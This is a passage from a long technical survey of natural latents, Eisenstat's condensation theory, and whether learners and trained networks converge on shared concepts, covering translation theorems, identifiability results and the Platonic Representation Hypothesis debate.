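The disagreement about method was sharper. In one essay Wentworth dealt with technical difficulties by "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". The reviewers observed that the Telephone theorem had been public for about a year and a half before anyone wrote out a full proof, which they ended up doing themselves. Wentworth defended his approach by arguing that formalising too early locks in the wrong definitions, and that academics spend too much effort making their work easy to defend.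 The reviewers agreed that this was a danger, but thought more precision would also help him reach true results faster. Later events support the reviewers' view. Two readers found the mistake in the 2025 resampling proof because Wentworth and Lorell had written it out step by step.

The lack of experiments worried the reviewers most, since Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical and had announced his tests almost two years earlier. He had run a few but had not written them up. An attempt to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of black and white cells, basically failed, but one on an image-generating network went well.

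Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched an experiment of their own on images of handwritten digits. A researcher would repeatedly resample one pixel at a time, given all the others, and check whether a 6 remained a 6. They warned that a network's model of the images might be too inaccurate for this to work. The coin example suggests another difficulty. If the model gives every possible image some probability, the 6 will eventually turn into something else, so the researcher would have to measure how long the 6 lasts.

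### What the work on natural latents has answered

One reviewer later wrote that the review's criticisms still stood, and regretted not making clear how much more optimistic Wentworth's writing was than the reviewers' own views. The natural latent theorems have since addressed some of the criticisms.

The complaint about infinite limits has the fullest answer. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem needs only two observables, and its bound includes an error for each condition. For the same 2,000 flips from which the redrawing process conserves nothing, the bound shows that the coin's bias nearly determines the median of the first batch. This is the kind of finite result Soares couldn't find, but it doesn't yet cover his windows because nobody has calculated the errors for them.

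The complaint about missing proofs is also mostly out of date. In 2023, the argument that the smallest mediator contains only redundant information was a sketch. The central theorem now establishes that a natural latent, where one exists, is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. A computer has also checked the result connecting stochastic and deterministic latents. The newer results are more precise than the Telephone theorem but cover fewer cases, because that theorem applies to every Markov chain, while many pairs of observables have no natural latent.

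Abstractability remains unproved. An exact natural latent has as much entropy as the observables have mutual information, so two copies of the film have a natural latent of nearly 40 billion bits. This equality does replace a vague claim about dimension with a measurable one, that distant parts of the world share few bits compared with what each contains. Whether that is true depends on physics, and the theorems don't settle it. Soares's question about why good summaries exist is also still open. The newer theorems assume what he wanted explained, because their redundancy condition requires each observable to determine the latent.

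Progress on discreteness is partial. Two exact natural latents over the same observables must be relabellings of each other, which rules out a continuous range of different ones. But the theorem doesn't distinguish a spinning gear's speed and temperature from weighted sums of the two. Choosing other observables can help, though someone still has to decide which parts of the world to compare. For example, two meshed gears kept at different temperatures share a speed, up to a fixed ratio, but not a temperature.

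That choice is now an explicit premise, since both agents must use the same X1 and X2. This is an improvement, but the midpoint and displacement of the two particles still have a different natural latent from their positions, and the complaint about encoding remains.

The link to learners is only slightly stronger than in 2023. The translation theorem gives an agent a reason to prefer natural latents if it wants to be sure that others can express its concepts. But Wentworth and Lorell assume two agents that already make the same predictions, so the theorem doesn't cover how they learned to make them. A commenter on the review asked for a theory of which abstractions a mind can learn, from how many examples and with how much computation, but the theorems don't provide one.

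The theorems also don't replace the missing experiments. The numerical example in the 2025 paper uses a coin, and a statistician could have named its useful summaries in advance. The "abstraction thermometer" that Wentworth planned in 2021 would have to find such summaries by itself.

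## Condensation, a different formal account of shared concepts

A natural latent is a single variable that explains everything its observables share. Often no single variable can do this. Suppose the ticket machine now prints tickets in threes. All three have the same colour, red or blue. The first two also have the same shape, square or round, while the third is always a triangle. Each ticket has its own border, thick or thin. The colour, the shape of the first two tickets and each of the three borders are independent 50/50 choices, so each carries one bit of information.

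The colour is the only feature that every ticket shows, but it doesn't mediate, because someone who knows the colour can still learn the second ticket's shape from the first. The three tickets therefore have no exact natural latent, although their structure is simple.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers cases like this. A model can have many latents, each assigned to a particular set of observables, and a model scores well if one can answer questions without reading much. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The score depends only on how much text the clerk fetches. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, it is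 better to put the equations in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk would fetch them twice for a guest who asks about both subjects.

Ordinary compression instead minimises the total amount of text. The clerk may then have to decompress all of it before answering any question.

### The score

Eisenstat's models have one latent, Λ_S, for each non-empty set S of observables, though most of these latents may be constants. S is the latent's scope. Each observable must be a function of the latents whose scope includes it.

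To answer a question about a set of observables Q, one reads every latent whose scope overlaps Q. The cost is the conditioned score:

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents whose scopes strictly contain S)

The sum runs over every S that overlaps Q. The entropies are conditional because anyone who reads Λ_S also reads the latents with wider scopes, so Λ_S needn't repeat what they contain.

The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the observables in question. Harwood (2026), a close reading also titled *Condensation*, explains that this is because the latents determine those observables and entropy is a lower limit on average code length. A condensation is perfect if its score equals H(X_Q) for every possible question.

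For the three tickets, the perfect condensation gives the colour a scope of all three tickets, the shape a scope of the first two, and each border a scope of its own ticket. Other models cost more, in bits:

| Question about | Perfect condensation | Each ticket stored separately | Everything in one latent | Shape given a scope of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First ticket | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
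| Third ticket | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| First and second | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| First and third | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Storing each ticket separately repeats the shared features, while storing everything in a single latent means everyone has to read all of it. The model in the last column has one mistake, which affects only someone asking about the third ticket by itself.

### When a perfect condensation exists

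*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives Eisenstat's two conditions for a perfect condensation. First, each observable in a latent's scope must by itself determine the latent. Second, Λ_S, the latent with scope S, must, given the latents whose scopes contain S, be independent of every other latent except those with scopes inside S. This second condition, called the Markov condition, ensures that nobody reads the same information twice.

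With only two observables, this is the same as having an exact natural latent. Let Λ have both observables in scope, and store a copy of each observable separately. The costs above the minimum are then

- H(Λ|X1) for a question about X1,
- H(Λ|X2) for a question about X2, and
- I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2) for a question about both.

All three are zero only if Λ is an exact natural latent. The two fair bits that agree 90% of the time therefore have no perfect condensation. If Λ is a copy of X1, answering questions about X2 uses 0.47 bits too many, which is the redundancy error found earlier.

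Three observables can fail in a new way. Suppose two tickets each show the result of a fair coin flip, and a third shows whether the results match. Any two tickets are independent, but together they determine the third. Adding and subtracting the scores for the seven possible questions shows that in a perfect condensation the latent with all three tickets in scope must have an entropy of

H(X1) + H(X2) + H(X3) − H(X1,X2) − H(X1,X3) − H(X2,X3) + H(X1,X2,X3)

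For the coloured tickets this equals 1 bit, the entropy of the colour. For the coin tickets it equals 3 − 6 + 2 = −1, which cannot be the entropy of any variable. This is why Demski warns that some distributions have no perfect condensation, even approximately. For any choice of latents for the coin tickets, the excesses for the three single-ticket questions and the question about all three add up to at least 1 bit.

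### The correspondence theorem

Eisenstat's exact theorem applies when Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. For any set S of those observables, the collection of all Alice's latents whose scopes include all of S is a function of Bob's matching collection, and vice versa.

The theorem matches collections of latents because Alice's and Bob's individual latents can differ. Bob's latent for the first ticket might record whether the border is thick. Alice's might record whether the border follows the rule that red tickets have thick borders and blue tickets have thin ones. Neither latent determines the other on its own, but each determines the other once the colour is known, and both collections include the colour.

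The theorem follows from repeated use of the central theorem about mediators and redundant latents. Let C be Alice's collection for all three tickets. The first ticket determines C, so Bob's latents with that ticket in scope also determine C, and so do his latents with the second ticket in scope. By the Markov condition, these two groups are independent given the latents they share, so C must be a function of the shared latents. Repeating the step with the third ticket shows that C is a function of Bob's latents with all three tickets in scope. Swapping Alice and Bob proves the other direction.

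Each direction uses only half of the assumptions. Alice's latents must be recoverable from single observables, and Bob's must satisfy the Markov condition. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem splits the assumptions in the same way, requiring Alice's latent to be redundant and Bob's to mediate.

The approximate theorem adds up the errors from these steps. Choose several groups of observables, A1 to An, each of which nearly determines C. Let G be those of Bob's latents whose scopes overlap every group. Then

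H(C|G) ≤ H(C|X_A1) + … + H(C|X_An) + m

where m is the total amount by which Bob's latents violate the Markov condition, measured as conditional mutual information. The choice of groups is free. Gillen and Chiang explain that one usually lets G be somewhat larger than the exact counterpart of C, to catch information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. The price is a less specific translation.

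### When one observable is not enough

Perfect condensation has the same weakness as redundancy, because a single observable has to reveal the latent. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) uses a coin's bias as an example of a latent shared by many flips. But suppose each of 1,000 flips is a separate observable, and the shared latent records which of 16 equal ranges contains the bias. A question about all the flips then takes about 728 bits to answer, which is close to the minimum of 726 and much better than the 1,000 bits needed if the flips are stored separately. However, a question about one flip takes 4.7 bits instead of 1.

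*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the requirement. In an "almost perfect" condensation, any large enough set of the observables in a latent's scope must nearly determine the latent. The definition also limits the number of latents and requires the Markov condition to hold approximately. In one example, each observation is the sum of two dice from a bag of biased dice. A single sum reveals little about either die, but each die contributes to many sums, and together those sums reveal its bias.

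If the latents' scopes also differ enough from one another, Eisenstat expects the latents of two almost perfect condensations to match one to one. Without that difference in scope, each of Alice's latents is still nearly determined by a small set of Bob's. Eisenstat has described these results informally and is still looking for the best way to state them.

The separation requirement is a problem for everyday objects. A scene might have one latent for a tree's position and others for its branches. Someone who sees no part of a branch may not know the tree's shape well, so recovering the tree latent takes a broad sample of the scene. But the sample has to leave out the branch for the two latents to count as separate. This works when the tree is much larger than the branch, but the scene also has features of every size in between. Eisenstat suspects that the colours at different points of a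 visual scene have no almost perfect condensation, even under a more flexible definition.

### Compared with natural latents

Neither theory guarantees that every distribution has good latents. Some latent variable model always exists, since one can store each observable separately, but it may score badly. Condensation succeeds in some cases where a single natural latent fails, such as the three coloured tickets. It therefore replaces the premise that a natural latent exists over the observables with the weaker premise that the observables have a good condensation. Nobody has established this weaker premise for trees or people.

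Condensation also handles many latents at once. From an approximate condensation, Gillen and Chiang construct a weak natural latent over any group of observables, meaning a latent that can still be recovered when any one observable is left out. They do this by combining every latent that applies to more than one member of the group. For the three tickets, these are the colour and the shape, which can be recovered from any two tickets. If the group has almost no structure shared by only some of its members, the latents that apply to the whole group form an ordinary natural latent.

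Conversely, a natural latent with small errors can be converted into a condensation in which every score exceeds its minimum by at most about twice the original error. Gillen and Chiang conclude that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

The two theories require almost the same initial agreement. Eisenstat calls the X's "given variables" because they don't have to be directly observed. They could be concepts that both agents already have. Demski describes the requirement as agreeing that these variables exist, which is less than agreeing on every question about them. But the theorem compares two sets of latents for one joint distribution, so Alice and Bob still have to assign the same probabilities to the given variables.

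Condensation depends more heavily than the natural latent theorems on agents dividing the data into the same variables. Every scope is a list of given variables, so agents who divide the data differently have no scopes to compare. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory relies too much on there being a universally correct way to represent the world, and prefers to look for what agents have in common. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, because it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct once the given variables are fixed.

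### What the theory says about learners

The score suggests that minds may organise information into shared concepts because they need to answer many questions without recalling everything they know. No theorem shows that evolution or neural network training lowers the score. It is therefore still an assumption that learning isolates the right latents, although condensation makes that assumption more precise. If two learners came close to the minimum score on every question, their concepts would correspond.

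Demski doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking. The assumption that someone reads every latent with an overlapping scope is important to the results but otherwise hard to justify. Suppose a clerk could fetch a separate notebook for each combination of questions. The shortest notebook would contain only the compressed answer, and there would be no reason for a shared notebook on differential equations. Demski suggests also penalizing the amount stored, since thousands of separate answers would repeat a great deal.

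The score also doesn't account for how much computation is needed. For the tickets that share an encrypted bit, Alice's latent would correctly score better than Bob's copy of the first ticket, but that wouldn't help Bob decrypt the bit.

Eisenstat's paper provides no algorithm for finding a good condensation. In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) ran what may be the first tests of the score on neural networks. Kirchner extracted features from the networks' activations, turned each feature into a yes/no latent, and set the latent's scope to the words it was correlated with. Some features came from a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation with a few directions chosen from a large set. Others came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, or from random directions.

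On artificial data with seven hidden yes/no concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing each observable separately. It also beat PCA on the openings of children's stories, and PCA beat the random directions. But PCA did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The sparse autoencoder used each of its few latents for a single word, while PCA divided the words into larger groups. The score can therefore distinguish good latents from bad ones, but the best method depends on the data.

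On random passages from the web, no method improved on separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of observables, which were the first word, the second word and so on. Story openings have a regular structure at those positions ("once upon a time there was a"), while random passages don't. Observables based on grammar, such as noun phrases, might reveal concepts that can't be found using word positions.

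None of these tests checked whether two good condensations agree. Kirchner proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their latents and scopes. Even if the latents and scopes matched, someone would still have to find out which latent a person's word refers to. Scopes would help a little, because a word that people apply to all three tickets is more likely to mean the colour than the shape.

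## Whether learners agree on predictions and on the division into observables

The translation theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Two learners with different experience are unlikely to do so.

A version for approximate agreement would be valuable. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper pointed out that if a superintelligence were not much better than people at predicting some part of the world, human concepts about that part would have to map approximately onto its own. Wentworth and Lorell had already looked for such a result in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). They hoped that the information in two agents' natural latents would differ by at most a fixed multiple of the KL divergence between the agents' predictions, but they found a counterexample.

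### Two agents 50 bits apart

A channel takes in a random string of a million bits, X1, and outputs another string, X2. If the channel works, X2 is a perfect copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is a random string unrelated to X1. Alice is almost sure the channel works and assigns a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, to it being broken. Bob assigns that same probability to it working.

Alice gives any matching pair of strings about 2^50 times the probability that Bob does, and Bob gives any non-matching pair about 2^50 times the probability that Alice does. The KL divergence between their distributions is therefore about 50 bits in each direction, which is small compared with a million.

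Alice's latent is X1 itself, which mediates exactly. If the channel is broken, someone who sees only X2 is missing a million bits, but Alice considers a broken channel so unlikely that the redundancy error is about a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is a constant. It is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit, because he expects the strings to share almost nothing.

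Both latents are natural to within very small errors, yet hers contains a million bits and his contains none. If the two learners agreed exactly about the observables, the theorem would limit the uncertainty about her latent given his to about two billionths of a bit, but here that uncertainty is a million bits. With strings of N bits and a probability of 2^−M, the divergence is about M bits and the errors are about N/2^M. N can be exponentially larger than M while the errors stay small, so no fixed multiple of the divergence is enough to bound the uncertainty.

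The problem arises because Bob's mediation error is an average that weights each outcome by the probability he gives it. A matching pair would share 999,950 bits of information that a constant can't explain, but Bob thinks such a pair is so unlikely that it hardly affects his error. Alice is almost certain that the pair will match.

### What survives approximate agreement

The counterexample needs Bob's latent to mediate only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper includes a lemma that covers the exact case. If a distribution Q fits a diagram exactly, any other distribution fits it to within its KL divergence from Q. Let Q be Bob's model and W the true distribution of the observables. If Bob's latent mediates exactly in his model, its mediation error in the real world is at most D(W‖Q), and the central theorem then gives

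H(Λ^A|Λ^B) ≤ D(W‖Q) + H(Λ^A|X1) + H(Λ^A|X2)

with every entropy calculated under W. D(W‖Q) is Bob's extra surprise compared with someone who knows the true odds, which is what training a predictive network reduces. If Alice is right about the channel, this is 50 bits, so any exact mediator Bob used would leave only about 50 of her million bits untranslated. This is close to one of the repairs that the 2024 essay suggests, which is to define natural latents over a single true distribution that both agents approximate.

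Another suggestion in the essay is to measure closeness differently, since a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that two distributions are intuitively alike. One alternative is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities two people give to the same event. For Alice and Bob it is almost 1, the maximum, because she is nearly certain the strings match and he is nearly certain they don't.

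A simple guarantee holds when this distance, t, is small. Suppose that in Alice's model, someone who sees only X2 would guess her latent f1(X1) wrongly with probability α. In Bob's model, the same guess is wrong with probability at most α + t. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the guess and f1(X1) are independent given Bob's latent. Two independent variables can't match more often than the most common value of either one occurs, so someone who knows Bob's latent and picks the most likely value of Alice's is wrong with probability at most α + t. A mediation error of ε bits adds at most √(0.35ε) to this bound, so all the conditions can be approximate.

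The guarantee limits how often translation fails, but not how many bits are lost when it does. Wentworth and Lorell prefer KL divergence because they want to connect natural latents to thermodynamics, which requires bounds in bits. Both guarantees also weaken as the observables grow. If a language model uses 0.01 more bits than necessary per token, its total divergence over 1,000 tokens is 10 bits, which is more than the entropy of many concepts. Settling whether approximate agreement is enough for a particular concept would require measuring the disagreement over observables large enough to reveal the concept, and showing that the resulting bound is smaller than the concept's entropy.

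### The proposed repair

In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a partial repair to the essay. Each agent builds a latent X′ by redrawing every observable given all the others. With two observables, the agent draws a new X1 using only X2 and a new X2 using only X1. For n observables, they proved that

E[D(P[X′|X]‖Q[X′|X])] ≤ n · D(P[X]‖Q[X])

where P and Q are the agents' models and the average is over what P predicts. The left side measures how differently the agents would set the latent after seeing the same data. It splits into one term for each observable, because the redraws are independent given X. By the chain rule, each term is at most the whole divergence between P and Q, and adding up n of them gives the bound.

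For the channel, the limit is 100 bits. Alice's redrawn strings are almost always copies and Bob's are almost always noise, so their latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the data, and the repair doesn't restore the translation they originally wanted. Wentworth and Lorell called the bound mediocre because of the factor n, though that factor matters little when there are few observables. Resampling can also make a latent's own errors grow without limit, as it did for the two alarms, which is a more serious problem.

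Some readers of the essay doubted that a repair was needed. One argued that a short experimental result can decide between two theories of the brain, and that researchers' concepts ought to change when it does. People with similar experience, or models with similar training data, probably don't differ the way Alice and Bob do.

This argument is persuasive for the channel, because Alice and Bob will agree on the channel's condition after a single use if it never changes. It is less persuasive for situations neither learner has encountered, where nothing has corrected their predictions.

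The same reader suggested that realistic agents would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis. This works well here. A variable that equals the transmitted string if the channel works, and is blank if it is broken, mediates exactly in both models. Its redundancy errors are less than a trillionth of a bit. Alice and Bob can therefore share this concept, although Bob expects to use it very rarely. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives the related theorem that if a latent stays approximately natural as the weights of a mixture change, it is also approximately natural over each component.

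Wentworth and Lorell also have a version of the theory that they consider robust to differences in predictions. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the measure based on program length described earlier. The agents then need the same data, divided in the same way, but not the same predictions. However, no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so real learners can only approximate the agents in this version.

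### Networks with nearly the same outputs

Machine-learning researchers study a similar question under the name of identifiability, meaning whether a model's outputs determine its internal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, considered networks that turn an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and have another such list, g(y), for each possible output y. The network's prediction is

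P(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

Many language models predict the next token this way. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, they agree on

log P(y|x) − log P(y0|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0))

for every pair of outputs. With enough varied outputs, these equations determine f(x), so each network's list is a linear function of the other's. Exact agreement therefore gives an easily computed translation in both directions, which is more than the natural latent theorem guarantees. But the result covers only the final layer, and the two lists must have the same length.

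Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can make nearly the same predictions without having linearly similar representations. For example, each network might assign every output a direction on a circle, one in the order cat, dog, ship, truck and the other in the order cat, ship, dog, truck. If both are very confident, they give nearly all the probability to "cat" for a picture of a cat, and the order affects only how they divide the rest. In a simulation of this kind, making the networks more confident reduced the KL divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of the linear similarity of their representations, on which 1 means a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

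This counterexample is stronger than the channel because the KL divergence does approach zero, but weaker because a non-linear function still connects the two networks' representations. The result therefore rules out only a simple translation between them.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, showed a similar rearrangement. One network put trucks between cars and ships, while a retrained copy put them between cars and horses. Their linear similarity was 0.55. The networks' test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The experiment therefore shows that equally good networks can differ, but it provides little evidence about networks whose predictions nearly agree. In tests on artificial data, wider networks had closer predictions and more similar representations.

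A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proves that closeness does guarantee similarity when it is measured between networks' logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. Differences between logits matter even for very unlikely outputs. If two networks' logits are close enough, their representations are nearly linear functions of each other, and a concept that is easy to read from one is easy to read from the other.

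KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if every output has a probability of at least some τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so τ can't exceed 1/50,000 and the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful in practice.

The paper also tested distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher had learned to recognise a bird's species and attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on species, but simple classifiers could barely recover the attributes from their representations. For one type of student trained on logits, the classifiers' accuracy was only 17 percentage points below the teacher's. But the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher, so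 part of their advantage may come from imitating it better overall.

A bound based on a kind of closeness that independently trained networks actually achieve would be decisive for those networks. Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 bound is too loose to apply to their own CIFAR-10 networks. An experiment could also vary how closely pairs of networks agree on unlikely outputs and check whether concepts become easier to translate between them as agreement improves.

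### When perfect agreement is not enough

Psychologists faced a related problem a century ago. Charles Spearman explained people's scores on different tests by a hidden factor, general intelligence, plus noise specific to each test. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Edwin Wilson pointed out that many different variables could serve as this factor. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, explains why the problem remains even when everyone agrees on the distribution of scores and on every parameter of the model.

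The scores predict only part of the factor, and the rest can be any suitable noise. If the best prediction from the scores explains a share R² of the factor's variance, two variables that both fit the model can have a correlation as low as 2R² − 1, which is zero when the scores explain half of the variance. Two psychologists could then agree about all the data and parameters while the variables they each call intelligence were uncorrelated.

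In natural latent terms, the factor mediates between the tests but isn't redundant, so learners would need more tests, rather than better agreement on predictions, to settle on the same factor. If each test shares half its variance with the factor, the lowest possible correlation between two equally valid versions of the factor is 0.5 with three tests, 0.8 with nine and 0.98 with 99. Peeters shows that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. As with coin flips, the factor is therefore closer to redundant over two big batches of tests than over single tests.

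### What counts as X1 and X2

How one groups the data can change the natural latent even when everyone makes the same predictions. Suppose the ticket machine prints pairs of tickets with the same colour and the same shape, and chooses each feature with a separate coin flip. Here are three ways to divide the four facts about a pair:

| X1 | X2 | Natural latent | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
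| First ticket | Second ticket | Colour and shape | 2 bits |
| Both colours | Both shapes | A constant | 0 bits |
| First ticket and second ticket's colour | Second ticket's shape | Shape | 1 bit |

Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible pair of tickets, but they divide each pair into different observables. Alice looks at one ticket at a time, and her natural latent is the colour and shape. Bob has one sensor for colours and another for shapes, which makes his natural latent a constant, so Alice can't express her latent in terms of his.

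Mixing the variables can remove an exact natural latent. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and a clerk copies down the result, with a 10% chance of error. One record lists the flip and whether the clerk made an error. These are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. Another record lists the flip and the clerk's copy. It contains the same information, but its entries are two fair bits that agree 90% of the time, and these have no exact natural latent.

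### Whether space and time supply the division

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as separate in space or time. This fits Wentworth's earlier reply that physics is local and that a mind's senses don't mix distant places. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses the example of two cameras in opposite corners of a room containing an elephant. Each camera's feed is an observable, and the intended latent is what is in the room.

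Dividing observables by time is especially hard for a learner to avoid, because any agent that plans has to predict later observations from earlier ones. Whatever information Bob uses to make these predictions as well as possible is a mediator between the earlier and later observations. He may prefer to sort the tickets' features by colour and shape, but if he also has to predict the second ticket from the first, he needs a latent that determines Alice's.

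Some latents also stay the same under many divisions. Suppose the machine prints ten tickets that share only a colour. Each ticket reveals the colour, and all ten are independent given it, so the colour is the natural latent for any split of the tickets into two non-empty groups. Alice could compare the first five tickets with the last five while Bob compared the odd-numbered tickets with the even-numbered ones. The agents don't need to agree on exact boundaries for a concept this widespread.

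But space and time don't settle every choice. They don't determine whether to compare events an hour apart or a week apart, and the natural latent for the cat that moves between two houses changes with the interval. They also don't determine how to describe several properties at the same place. Suppose an animal's position along a valley is independent of its position across it, with variances of 9 and 1. If an observer describes the same positions using axes turned by 45 degrees, the two new coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 and no exact natural latent.

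For a given concept, a researcher could calculate the natural latent under many divisions of a simulated world and see how often it stays the same. A theorem could show which latents stay the same under every division into sufficiently large, separate regions. Neither result would establish that learners use those divisions. To test that, researchers could choose the same X1 and X2 for two trained networks and measure whether each network's internal variables mediate between X1 and X2.

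## Whether trained networks converge on the same representations

Researchers have usually compared how two trained networks arrange the same inputs, and have rarely measured mediation or redundancy inside the networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and inputs with similar lists count as close together. If cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes in one network, researchers can check whether the same is true in another.

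### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, just as networks see only images and text produced by the real world.

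To measure similarity, they found each item's k nearest neighbours in one network and counted how many were also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The score is the average share of neighbours that match. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more visual tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A pair scored well if the language model arranged the captions the way the vision model arranged the pictures. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

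They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that certain networks converge in an idealised world. These networks learn to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. The best representation f satisfies

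f(a)·f(b) = log(P[a|b]/P[a]) + constant

where P[a|b] is the probability of seeing a close to b. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, then two pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The right-hand side is therefore the same for both, and a network trained on pictures ends up with the same similarities as one trained on captions.

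The proof assumes an idealized world in which a picture and its caption determine each other, so the event behind them is an exact natural latent. Real captions leave things out. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis more generally, with one hidden space that generates every kind of observation. A point in that space mediates between a picture and its caption because it fixes both. But the caption "a dog on a beach" doesn't specify where the dog is standing, so the point can't be recovered from the caption alone and isn't redundant. A natural latent could contain only information present in both the picture and the caption. Huh and colleagues make a similar concession, suggesting that the mutual information between two kinds of input limits how far their representations can align.

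*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The natural latent conditions avoid this problem because they relate a latent to observables, not to reality as a whole.

### What remains under better controls

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways bigger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. First, centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among a set of items. When the list of numbers a network uses to represent each item is long compared with the number of items, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated networks. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each provide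 900 chances to find a good match by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis many times with the captions shuffled so that they no longer matched their pictures, then measured how far the real score exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

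*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the neighbour scores. With only 1,024 items to choose from, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, so two networks can agree on that neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of networks that handled the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

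They found a similar limit with photographs of everyday objects and captions of 500 words. On one measure, the correlation between two networks' lists of distances, a vision model and a language model reached only 51–58% of the level for two vision models. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100–250 words. Most of the agreement was about broad categories, and each kind of network arranged the details in its own consistent way.

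The trend with ability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the 2024 study. When they measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests, the original trend predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their average. The trend partly continued when they used the 2024 study's benchmarks, which are closer to what language models learn in training.

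Shi, Han and colleagues replied to both critiques in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They showed that correcting the best match over all layers for chance can remove a real trend, because the level expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They also argued that the collapse on larger collections is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024.

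The scale effect is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on the same kind of input passed the same finer test. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but differ in the details. Whether their overall geometry converges as the models get larger is still an open question.

A fourth group's paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), gives a different answer by separating relationships between items from the distances between them. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items, and reports that they converge. But every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so the tree result mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result.

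### Translating between networks without paired examples

If two networks arranged their representations of the world in nearly the same way, a researcher could match those representations without being told which items correspond. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. For each category, they averaged a vision model's representations of pictures and, separately, a language model's representations of descriptions. They then looked among the roughly 3.6 million possible pairings for the one that made the distances between the picture averages agree best with the distances between the description averages.

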